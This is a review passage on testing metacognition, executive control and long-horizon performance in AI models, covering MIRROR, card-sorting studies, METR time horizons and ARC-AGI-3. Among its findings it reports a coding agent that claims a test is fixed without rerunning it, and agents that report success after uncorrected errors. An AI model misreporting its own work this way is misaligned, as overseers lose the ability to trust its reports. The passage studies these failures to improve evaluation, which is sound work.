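Sackett and colleagues expect ability to predict maximum performance better than typical performance. In US Army research in the 1980s, soldiers did tasks such as repairing a broken radio while an observer ticked off the steps. Most soldiers will try hard for a short time with someone watching, so the result depends mainly on skill. Their typical performance over months of ordinary work also depends on how hard they try when no one is watching.

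### The case that general ability is enough

In the 1990s, Malcolm Ree and his colleagues studied tests for US Air Force recruits and found that, once they knew a recruit's general ability, scores for more specific abilities added little to predictions of success in training and on the job. They summed up their findings as "not much more than *g*". Training still provides the best support for this view. According to Sackett and colleagues, ability is the best available predictor where employers invest in long and expensive training, although nobody had rechecked the training studies for the same overcorrection.

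The claim is about adding cognitive tests to other cognitive tests, which correlate strongly with one another. That puts them near the last row of the table about IQ and persistence, where a useful measure adds nothing. The result doesn't extend to measures that have little in common with *g*. *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment* describes psychomotor ability as largely independent of cognitive ability. If so, almost everything a psychomotor test predicts about flying is new information. Similarly, the five other hiring methods add 28 points to an ability test because they measure more than reasoning.

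### McGrew's model of learning

McGrew, who is also an author of *A Definition of AGI*, proposed in 2022 that psychologists should not assess students by cognitive ability alone. He revived an old division of the mind into cognition, affect (feeling) and conation, the part of motivation that turns knowledge and desire into action. His model describes learning in steps:

1. Personality, mainly conscientiousness and openness to experience, influences motivation.
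2. Motivation includes a student's interests, goals and beliefs about their own competence. It moves the student from a wish to an intention, and then to a commitment to act.
3. Self-regulation takes over once the student begins. The student monitors the work, keeps it going and corrects it.
4. Together, motivation and self-regulation determine how the student invests seven CHC abilities, including fluid reasoning, working memory and speed.
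5. The investment produces three kinds of acquired knowledge: general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics.

The seven abilities and three kinds of knowledge match the ten domains of the AGI Score one for one. The score thus covers the last two steps and omits the first three, which in McGrew's model put the abilities to use. The two works have different purposes, since a school psychologist wants to help a student and Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure a machine's cognition. One can consistently think that motivation matters for learning and that a measure of cognition should exclude it.

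McGrew calls the model "clearly speculative" and says it needs research, but parts of it have support. He cites large studies in which measures of motivation and personality improved predictions of school achievement beyond cognitive measures. He also cites average effects of 0.49 standard deviations for programs that try to raise motivation and 0.69 for programs that teach students to regulate their own learning. These programs provide better evidence of cause than correlations do, but the outcomes included motivation as well as attainment, so the effect on attainment alone may be smaller. *Much ado about grit* suggests that programs to increase grit may have only weak effects. McGrew also warns against confusing self-regulated learning with metacognition or executive functioning, so evidence for his model only partly supports including those two.

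### What comes with a human test-taker

Like factor analysis, studies of incremental validity understate the importance of abilities that nearly everyone has. People who take an intelligence test can usually get to the room, hold a pencil, remember why they came and plan their day around the test. Measuring these abilities would add almost nothing to a prediction of job performance, even though anyone without them would fail at the job. The studies of job performance are an extreme case, because most of them tested people who were already employed and so had shown that they could get to work and keep track of what they were doing there.

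Personnel psychologists distinguish between a sample, which is a piece of the relevant behaviour, such as repairing a radio in a test for radio technicians, and a sign, which indicates something else. A human test score is a sample of reasoning, but employers can also treat it as a sign that the person will cope with the job, because people who reason well nearly always have the other necessary abilities too.

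AI systems come with no such guarantee. Suppose a job requires reasoning, which a test covers, and remembering in the afternoon what one set out to do in the morning, which it does not. To use invented numbers, if 99 in 100 high-scoring people have the second ability, an employer can safely leave it untested. If only 30 in 100 high-scoring AI systems had it, the same score would be a poor predictor of how well they do the job, even if the test measured reasoning perfectly.

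Hendrycks and colleagues' definition compares AI with a "well-educated adult." Becoming well educated takes years of attendance, deadlines and revision, and in Duckworth and Seligman's study self-discipline predicted both attendance and grades. The human standard therefore includes persistence that the definition's ten domains don't test.

Reynolds (2025) makes a related criticism in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objecting that the AGI Score treats intelligence as a flat checklist on which a system is tested once. His example is a system without long-term memory storage, which is on the checklist, but the objection applies at least as strongly to abilities the checklist omits.

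A defender could reply that abilities depend on one another in machines too. Fourati argues that an extreme weakness in one domain usually impairs a person's overall functioning, and he wants to apply the same principle to AI. If the dependence comes from the demands of the tasks, a system could hardly earn full marks in all ten domains without many of the omitted abilities. For instance, a system that learns new material and uses it a week later must have some way of keeping track of what it has learned. A system trained on an enormous amount of human writing might also pick up human habits of planning and checking.

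This reply is most plausible for metacognition and executive control, which help with many of the tasks on the checklist. It is weaker for initiative, because the grader starts every task, and weakest for control of a body, which none of the tasks requires. Even for planning and self-monitoring, the grader's instructions or the software around a model could do work that people do for themselves. Only tests of the systems themselves can show which of these abilities they have.

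## Controlled tests of metacognition and executive control in AI models

A poor test result shows that an AI model lacks an ability only if nothing else explains the result. Designers of controlled tests therefore keep the required knowledge and reasoning simple, or measure them separately, so that the result depends mainly on one ability. Researchers published many such tests of metacognition and executive control in 2025 and 2026. Some compared models with small groups of people: 20 in one study, 11 in another and five in a third.

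### Calibration, sensitivity and control

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a long review, distinguishes between the calibration and the sensitivity of a model's confidence. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. A sensitive model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Fleming and colleagues measured this sensitivity in patients with brain lesions. Metacognition also includes control, which for a model means acting on doubt by checking an answer, asking for help or declining to answer.

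Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. Model A's stated confidence is always 95%. Model B's is 90% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Model C's is always 70%. A test that counts only right answers would give all three the same score.

The Brier score is the average, over all answers, of the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better.

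Model A: 0.7 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.27

Model B: 0.7 × (0.90 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.30 − 0)² = 0.03

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Brier score | Calibration error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 95% | 70% | 0.27 | 25 points | 0.5 |
| B | 90% when right, 30% when wrong | 70% | 0.03 | 16 points | 1 |
| C | Always 70% | 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers at that confidence are right. Sensitivity here is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative. Model C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a user decide which answers to check. Model B is less well calibrated, but a user could catch all 30 of its mistakes by checking every answer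 with confidence below 50%. For this reason, *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) argues that a less accurate model that flags its errors is often more useful.

None of these figures measures control. Model B could still act on all 100 answers, including those it gave 30% confidence, and would then make the same 30 mistakes as model A.

The Brier score also rewards a model for knowing the answers. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right and always states 95% confidence scores about 0.05, close to model B, although its confidence doesn't indicate which five answers are wrong. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) raises this objection to the usual measures and tries to separate what a model knows from how well its confidence tracks that knowledge. An earlier version used a standard measure from psychology that compares sensitivity with accuracy, but that measure requires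 questions with two possible answers. On open-ended questions it comes out near 1, the value for ideal self-monitoring, whatever the model does, so Cacioli replaced it.

### How well confidence tracks the truth

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, older language models gave well-calibrated scores to the options in multiple-choice questions, and researchers could train them to predict, before seeing the options, whether they would know the answer. Later training with human feedback, which turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, worsened GPT-4's calibration, possibly because the scoring systems used in such training favour confident replies. Models are mostly overconfident when they state their confidence in words.

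Metacognitive sensitivity varies with the task, subject and model. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports it in models that had to choose between diagnoses and rate their confidence.

In *MIRROR*, the broadest of the recent tests, Wang (2026) gave 16 models from eight developers 5,000 questions in eight subject areas. Each question came in five forms, each in a fresh conversation. In the first four, the model could, respectively, bet between 1 and 10 points on its answer, decline to answer, choose between an easy and a hard question, and pass the question to a calculator, a search engine or a human reviewer. In the fifth, it answered freely, and Wang looked for hedging words. A model with real doubts about a question should show them in all five forms.

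These models got between 28% and 51% of the questions right when answering freely. Their average Brier score was 0.315, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by stating 50% confidence every time. Wang also concludes that every model was overconfident, because all of them had a positive MIRROR gap. This argument is weaker, since the gap is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when betting and its accuracy when answering freely. It can't be negative, and it doesn't involve the model's stated confidence.

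Predicting success on combined tasks was harder still. If a model is right on 70% of questions in each of two subjects, it will get both halves of a two-part task right only about 49% of the time, assuming the halves are independent. Wang wrote 112 tasks that each combined two subjects and asked the models how likely they were to succeed. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none got more than 54% right. This matters for long tasks, where an agent has to judge its chance of getting every step right.

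### From doubt to action

Wang then tested control with 597 tasks, each with two parts from different subjects. A model's weak subjects were those where its accuracy on the earlier questions was below its own median. For the parts in weak subjects, Wang counted how often the model answered without a tool and got the answer wrong. Declining or using a tool did not count as a failure.

| Condition | Confident failures in weak subjects |
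|---|---|
| The model works as usual | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores by subject | 60.5% |
| The model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| A separate program uses the scores to decide what the model may do alone | 14.3% |

Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control, not monitoring. The first two rows support this, because telling a model where it was weak changed nothing. The fall in the last row is less informative, because the program took work in weak subjects away from the model and so prevented most of the failures it could have made there. About 39% of the handovers were unnecessary, and the calculation assumes that the recipient always gets the work right. With a helper who was right half the time, the share of successful work rose from 37% to about 48%. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang gives 56% and 21% for the first and last conditions, so the size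 of the effect is uncertain too.

Twenty people also took the test, and none of them made a confident failure, while the best model failed on 39% of the weak-subject parts. But the participants got nearly everything right on the earlier questions, so even their "weak" subjects were hardly weak, and they would make few confident mistakes simply because they made few mistakes. The comparison shows that these people were better at the tasks, but it doesn't separate their control from their ability.

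*TRIAGE* (2026) tests control by having a model decide, before it starts work, what to spend limited resources on. It finds "substantial and uneven gaps" in current models' ability to do this. Some of the questions have no answer, and models differ a lot in how well they recognize these. Longer reasoning helped on average.

Training may be part of the cause. According to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), developers often optimize systems to give answers rather than admit uncertainty, and the available controls tend to produce either full compliance or complete refusal. A human assistant can also ask a question or do the part of the job that is clear.

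*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out that a model with good search tools may rarely make things up and still be unaware of its own limits. Tools also give a model more to decide, such as when to look something up, when it has enough information and when to stop. The AGI Score's hallucination questions forbid search, so they can't test the decision to search, which would be a good way to observe control.

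### Card sorting, colour words and towers as text

Researchers have also given models the tests that neuropsychologists use for executive control. Each test changes when it becomes a conversation.

| Test | What a person has to do | What changes for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Card sorting | Work out a hidden rule from feedback, keep to it, and drop it when the feedback changes | All earlier cards and feedback stay in the text |
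| Searching boxes for tokens | Remember which boxes are empty | All earlier choices stay in the text |
| Stroop | Hold back the habit of reading in order to name the ink colour | Text has no ink, so the tester has to describe it, and accuracy replaces the delay |
| Tower puzzles | Plan several moves ahead in the head | The model can write out every move, and the solution is well known |

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh explain that language models keep nothing between turns, so the tester must send them the whole history each time, which removes the memory load. To measure the effect, they gave the tests to 11 people with and without the history. With the history, the average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 on the box search and from 0.78 to 0.84 on card sorting. They argue that card sorting still measures flexibility,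 because the current rule never appears in the history and the model has to infer it.

In the card sorting test, a player completes a rule by getting five cards in a row correct, and the score for that rule is 5 divided by the number of cards it took. Suppose there are three possible rules and each choice fits only one of them. When the rule changes without warning, even a perfect player gets the first card wrong and then has two rules left to try. They need six or seven cards, which gives a score of 0.83 or 0.71 and an average of about 0.77. The human score of 0.78 was therefore close to the best possible, as is any model score in the human range.

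Experiments from 2025 gave conflicting results on whether models can switch rules as well as people do. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) tested models on a text version of a card-sorting task, with 102 cards and 30 different prompts. All the models were far less accurate than people. People stop using the old rule once they have worked out the new one, but the models kept making errors based on the old rule however long they had been exposed to the new one. Their accuracy also fell as the conversation grew longer. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), all the models except DeepSeek's found the first rule in fewer rounds than people did. Those same models then made more errors from sticking with an old rule than errors of other kinds, whereas people did the opposite. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive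 Flexibility* (2025) reported the result stated in its title. The first two papers' results are compatible if models were good at finding a rule but poor at abandoning it.

By March 2026, Haznitrama and colleagues had tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Card sorting was the models' strongest test, and the best models matched or beat the 11 human participants on the text version. Weaker models still failed when the cards were pictures, and most of their errors came after they had found the right rule. They either drifted away from it or went back to a rule that feedback had already shown to be wrong. Both are failures to maintain a rule, which people also show after frontal lobe damage. The AGI Score's card-sorting item, which GPT-5 failed in 2025, probably no longer separates the strongest models from people.

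In the box search, by contrast, GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when the same information also came as text. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember, while models struggle to use information they already have. But a model that misreads pictures would show a similar gap, so they sorted the errors by type to separate the two explanations. Weaker models often named boxes that did not exist, which suggests trouble with reading the picture or following the instructions. The stronger models mostly reopened boxes they had already found empty, which looks more like a failure of control. Results also varied from run to run. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run would have been weak evidence of its ability.

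Stroop-type tests set a habit against an instruction. All the models in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* did worse on incongruent trials, in which two cues point to different answers. People do too, so a drop in accuracy is not in itself a defect, and it is more useful to compare its size with the drop in people. The AGI Score sets its limit for the Stroop task in milliseconds, but testers have no comparable delay to measure when the colour is described.

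Tower tasks are the hardest of these tests to interpret when given as text. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so ten disks need 1,023 moves. The puzzle can be solved by moving all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moving the largest disk, and then moving the others on top of it. A model that has learned this rule from its training data doesn't have to plan. If it must write out a thousand moves, the test mostly measures whether it can follow a rule for a long time. If it may write a program instead, the test measures even less of its planning ability.

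### What the Kaggle competition produced

DeepMind's competition for new tests of neglected faculties ran on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, from March 17 to April 16, 2026. Burnell and colleagues offered $10,000 apiece for the top two entries in each of the five tracks and $25,000 apiece for the four best entries overall.

Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, was one winner in the executive functions track. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, explains that the winning strategy had to be obvious and the arithmetic easy, so that a loss would point to poor control. In the farm games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them. Midway through, the goal changes. In one game, a Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this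 a critical mistake, wrote that it had to finish what it had started, and kept building. The model noticed its error but didn't correct it, much like patients with goal neglect who can state a rule that they aren't following.

In the battle games, three creatures fight three others, and the player has to discover which creature beats which. In one version, these relations reverse halfway through. Qwen3-30B, a small open model, found a good matchup on its third turn but spent about ten more turns retesting the bad ones. By the time it committed to the good matchup, the relations had reversed, and it did not look for other matchups. All five people who tried these games found them trivial. zxsimon gives single games as examples instead of a table of scores, so the account doesn't show how often models fail.

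In the metacognition track, entrants favoured composite scores. *Prajna-Bench* (2026) tested seven models on 100 items in three separate runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 0.58, followed by GPT-5.4 at 0.53, and Gemma-3-27B scored lowest at 0.30. If the score were the share of 100 items passed, its standard error would be about 0.05, so the order of the top two may be due to chance. The leaderboard includes no human scores, so it is hard to tell whether 0.58 is good.

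Submissions to the executive functions track also included clinical tests. *ExProf-Bench* (gedp, 2026) tested 33 models on 150 items from six tasks and left one task out of its final index. Fixed programs graded the answers, so no model judged another. gedp based the tasks on established neuropsychology but does not claim that the results are equivalent to a diagnosis in people.

The evidence about the grand prizes is weaker. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on the trade site nocode.tech, reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty. It also reports that Hacker News commenters accused another winning entry of being AI-generated.

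The competition produced new tests but not the representative human samples that Burnell and colleagues want for comparison. They also want people and AI systems to take a test under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools.

### Familiar tests, prompts and self-reports

Published tests may be in a model's training data, so Burnell and colleagues want private tests that no developer has seen. New items don't fully solve this problem for neuropsychological tests. A program can deal new cards every time in the card sorting test, but descriptions dating back to the 1940s explain that the rule is colour, shape or number and that it changes without warning. A person has to discover the change, which is the hardest part of the test, but a model that recognizes the test already knows to expect it. Familiarity with the test could explain a pass but not a failure, so the old failures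 at card sorting are better evidence than the recent successes, although they come from models that developers have since replaced.

Small changes in a test's format can also shift its results. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models matrix puzzles as text, once with eight options and once with a free answer. GPT-5 scored 54% with options and 61% without them, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% to 39%, so the format determined which model scored higher. Switching off extended reasoning improved results on the multiple-choice version. Long reasoning also hurt some models in Turn Bench, though it helped on average with the unanswerable questions in *TRIAGE*. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* reports that the confidence scale substantially affects measured sensitivity because models tend to give round numbers, and *Rescaling confidence* (2026) compares several scales for this reason.

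zxsimon suggests thinking of any score as a model's capability multiplied by how well the prompt draws it out, and testing over a range of prompts. One failure under one prompt is then weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Consistent failure under many prompts is much stronger, and a system that needs exactly the right prompt to control itself has a practical weakness anyway.

The third objection is to self-reports, since a model that writes "I am 80% sure" may be repeating a phrase that human raters liked. zxsimon therefore prefers to infer confidence from choices. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and declining earns nothing. A model that thinks it has a probability p of being right expects p − 3 × (1 − p) points from answering. This is positive only if p is above 0.75, so answering implies confidence above 75%. The tester can narrow the range by changing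 the penalty. This method assumes that the model tries to maximize its points and doesn't mind risk.

Bets measure confidence well only if the betting rule is right. In Wang's version, a model wins or loses the number of points it bets. A model that is more than 50% confident should therefore bet the maximum of 10, whether its confidence is 55% or 99%, so the size of the bet reveals little. Wang acknowledges this flaw and bases the main result on whether models went ahead with the work or handed it over.

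Models' actions are better evidence of metacognition than their statements, but the statements are still some evidence. *TRIAGE* cites an experiment in which models learned to monitor and steer a small part of their own internal activity, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes. This access covers activity at the moment rather than a judgment about a whole task. It is also sensible to be cautious about the label "metacognition". Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, describes his five tests of confidence as probes of calibration, "not a validated metacognition scale".

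### Changing one thing at a time

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes a method that deals with some of these problems. It evaluates an agent's entire run on a task, including its tool calls, their results and its revisions, because two agents with the same success rate can fail for different reasons. The tester runs the agent on a task, makes one controlled change (a perturbation) and runs the agent again. Any difference in behaviour beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the change.

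| Criterion | What the tester changes | Sign of a capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Relevant or irrelevant details | It responds only to the relevant ones |
| Temporal continuity | Facts that later information contradicts, or the delay before a fact matters | It remembers the fact and notices the contradiction |
| Multimodal coordination | Which tools or kinds of input are available | It does better with all of them than with the best single one |
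| Adaptive interaction | Planted errors in what the tools return | It changes its approach to suit the error |
| Metacognitive monitoring | Difficulty, including tasks that have no solution | It predicts its own success, spends more effort on harder tasks and reports failure unprompted |

Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 1. For adaptive interaction, the score could be the share of runs in which the agent changes its approach after a failure. If the tester plants an error in each of 20 runs and the agent changes its approach in 5 of them, the score is 0.25. The tester keeps the five scores separate because an average would not show which part of the system had failed.

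Upreti and colleagues illustrate the need for controlled tests with a coding agent that has to fix a failing test. The agent correctly suspects that a comparison should use "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", and it edits the file. The next test run shows a different error. The agent edits the file again, accidentally restores the original mistake, and reports that the test is fixed without running it again. Each step could look reasonable alone, and an ordinary benchmark would record only that the task failed. The sequence shows that the agent lost track of its own edit, treated a new error as the old one, and had no rule for checking its work before stopping.

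Changing a benchmark task makes memorized answers less useful, because the original solution may be wrong for the changed version. The method also compares an agent's runs on the two versions, so a quirk of the prompt that affects both runs matters less. Each perturbation needs only one extra run of an existing task, plus repeats to measure chance variation. Most of the effort goes into designing good perturbations for each task.

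Upreti and colleagues have not tested their proposal on an agent. The profiles in their paper are illustrative estimates, and they leave the exact scoring rules to whoever builds the benchmark. Their central prediction, that agents with equal success rates but different profiles will fail in different ways once deployed, is still untested. They also acknowledge that planted errors may not resemble real ones and that perturbation misses slow changes, such as an agent drifting from its commitments over several weeks. To catch slow changes, they propose observing agents at work over long periods.

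## Tests of AI agents on long tasks and in unfamiliar environments

Some failures appear only when a task is long. An agent may misread a file at its tenth step, build on the mistake for an hour, and report success at the end. The AGI Score's 1-point planning item can't detect this, because it ends with a written plan that nobody carries out. A wrong idea along the way doesn't matter if the final plan is right. In a long task, each step changes the situation for the next, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder or emails the wrong customer has to deal with the consequences.

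### How errors compound

If a single wrong step ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right with probability p has a pⁿ chance of finishing a task of n steps.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right will usually fail a 100-step task in which every step must be correct, while one that gets 99.9% right will usually succeed. Their scores on a test of single steps would be nearly the same.

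The calculation is often too pessimistic because it treats every error as final. If an agent that is 99% reliable at each step notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Success on long tasks therefore depends heavily on metacognitive control, which Wang found to be weak in the models he tested.

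The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly over tasks. An agent might do half its tasks perfectly and get 2% of the steps wrong in the other half, perhaps because it has misunderstood those tasks. Its average reliability would still be 99% per step, but it would finish 57% of its 100-step tasks.

In other cases the calculation is too optimistic, because an agent can get its steps right and still stop too early. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) has 46 tasks, such as reproducing a scientific experiment, in which an agent types commands into a computer for hundreds of steps. Even when many of their steps were sound, agents often failed because they could not keep making progress, check that they had finished, or stay within their budget.

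### METR's time horizon

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully. According to a review on the personal blog emptysqua.re, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or didn't finish within eight hours.

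According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then ran each model about eight times on each of the same tasks and fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time humans take. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

In the invented example below, doubling the length of a task halves the model's odds of success.

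| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. These figures don't measure how long the model itself works, which may be only minutes. The 80% figure matters more to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, because the model fails half of four-hour tasks.

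The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019. For two models from early 2025, it was 50 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and nearly two hours (o3). The horizon doubled about every seven months. If this trend continued, it would reach about 7 hours in December 2026 when projected from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 14 hours when projected from o3, though the true figure may well be higher.

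Horizons of this length are hard to measure. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR's January update (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the uncertainty range was 4.4 times the estimate with the old set of tasks and 2.3 times with the new set.

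Counting only successful people also makes tasks look shorter than they are. If two people finish in two and eight hours and two others run out of time, the task counts as four hours long, although half of those who tried it needed more than eight. This makes a model's horizon too short, because METR credits the model with a four-hour task.

Long tasks tend to require more knowledge as well as more planning. One way to separate the two is to test a model on the pieces of a task and then on the whole. A model that gets each of ten pieces right 95% of the time should finish the whole about 60% of the time. If it finishes only 40% of the time, the missing 20 points come from joining the pieces together. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) examines what long tests add to matched short ones.

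### Games without instructions

Unlike METR's agents, which are told what to do, an agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to work out the aim for itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation created and describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognizable objects and conventions such as green for "go". The model is told in its prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning means.

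Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules that the player discovered in earlier ones. The player has to find out what the keys do, infer the rules, guess which situation counts as a win, and plan a way to reach it. The foundation simulated random play to make sure that players could rarely win by luck, though it accepted some lucky wins on the easy opening levels.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

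level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among the testers who completed the level, and a cap limits the credit for beating it. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the median tester gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Official runs stop at five times the median. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it needed twice as many actions on those three levels, it would score 10%.

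The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games, but this does not mean that a typical player can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48%.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best models scored 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6), 0.40% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 0.20% (GPT-5.4) and 0.10% (Grok 4.20). An agent that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and then stopped would have scored 6.7%. The models could hardly explore under these conditions.

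By November, ARC Prize listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. In September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Once a strong model had grasped the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. Success in these games seems to depend more on understanding the rules than on avoiding slips over a long series of moves.

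Many weaker models still fail ARC-AGI-3, even some that reason well. In ARC-AGI-2, an older test from the same organization, a model sees a few examples of a rule that changes one picture into another and must apply the rule to a new picture. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% and 7.78% in July. The AGI Score tests the same kind of reasoning as ARC-AGI-2, on problems that don't change while the model works on them. In people, ability on such problems might be a good sign that someone can also explore an unfamiliar game, but in these models it was not.

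Some of the rise may come from familiarity with the tests. The foundation believes that developers had trained their models, whether on purpose or not, on material very close to the first two ARC tests. Its evidence is that a Gemini model named the correct colours for the numbers in a puzzle, although the prompt did not contain the colour code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation scores models on private games that it deliberately made unlike the public ones. A perfect score is therefore unlikely to come from memorized solutions, but developers could still have trained models on many similar games.

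### Does the ability belong to the model or to the harness?

OpenAI began examining the test because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an old open problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8%. The low score was partly due to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and discarded the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and a few short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time it moved.

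OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a conversation that has grown too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games almost tripled, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. ARC Prize now reports results both with its own harness and with one adapted to how the developer stores context.

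| Model | ARC Prize's own harness | Harness that retains reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, on the easier public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3% figure comes from ARC Prize, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* in November 2026.

Results at different levels of reasoning effort help explain the gap. With ARC Prize's harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned before each action. When it kept its earlier reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with the reasoning setting at "none". With ARC Prize's harness, the model probably used much of its extra reasoning to recover what the harness had discarded.

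ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the plain harness, where the model has to decide which notes to keep. Astra showed skill at this, inventing a compact code for the positions of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans. But the human testers had no notepad, and they did not forget their reasoning after every move. The harness that retains reasoning therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people, and the lower score with the plain harness is better read as a measure of how well a model copes with that forgetting.

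A harness can also contain part of the solution. The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three of the public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game. The harness included a strategy that worked in some games and was useless in others. OpenAI's two settings contain no strategy for any game, and Astra's gain held on games that OpenAI had not seen. The ability to explore and plan therefore seems to come from the model combined with a general-purpose memory.

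Hendrycks and colleagues might object that this is one of their "capability contortions", in which working memory substitutes for long-term storage. The objection is weak for the games in ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation designed to be played in about 20 minutes. It would matter for a project lasting several weeks, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test.

In a more advanced setup, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. These programs did much of the planning, but Astra had written them and decided what they were for. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no tools.

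*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) points out that changing the description of an ARC-AGI-3 game, or leaving out the images, creates a different environment even though the underlying game is the same. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which description the agent was given and whether it received the images.

### Paid freelance projects

Most jobs lack the clear rules of games. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 paid projects, most of them samples of past work bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. They took the professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects for which at least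 two of the three judge that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

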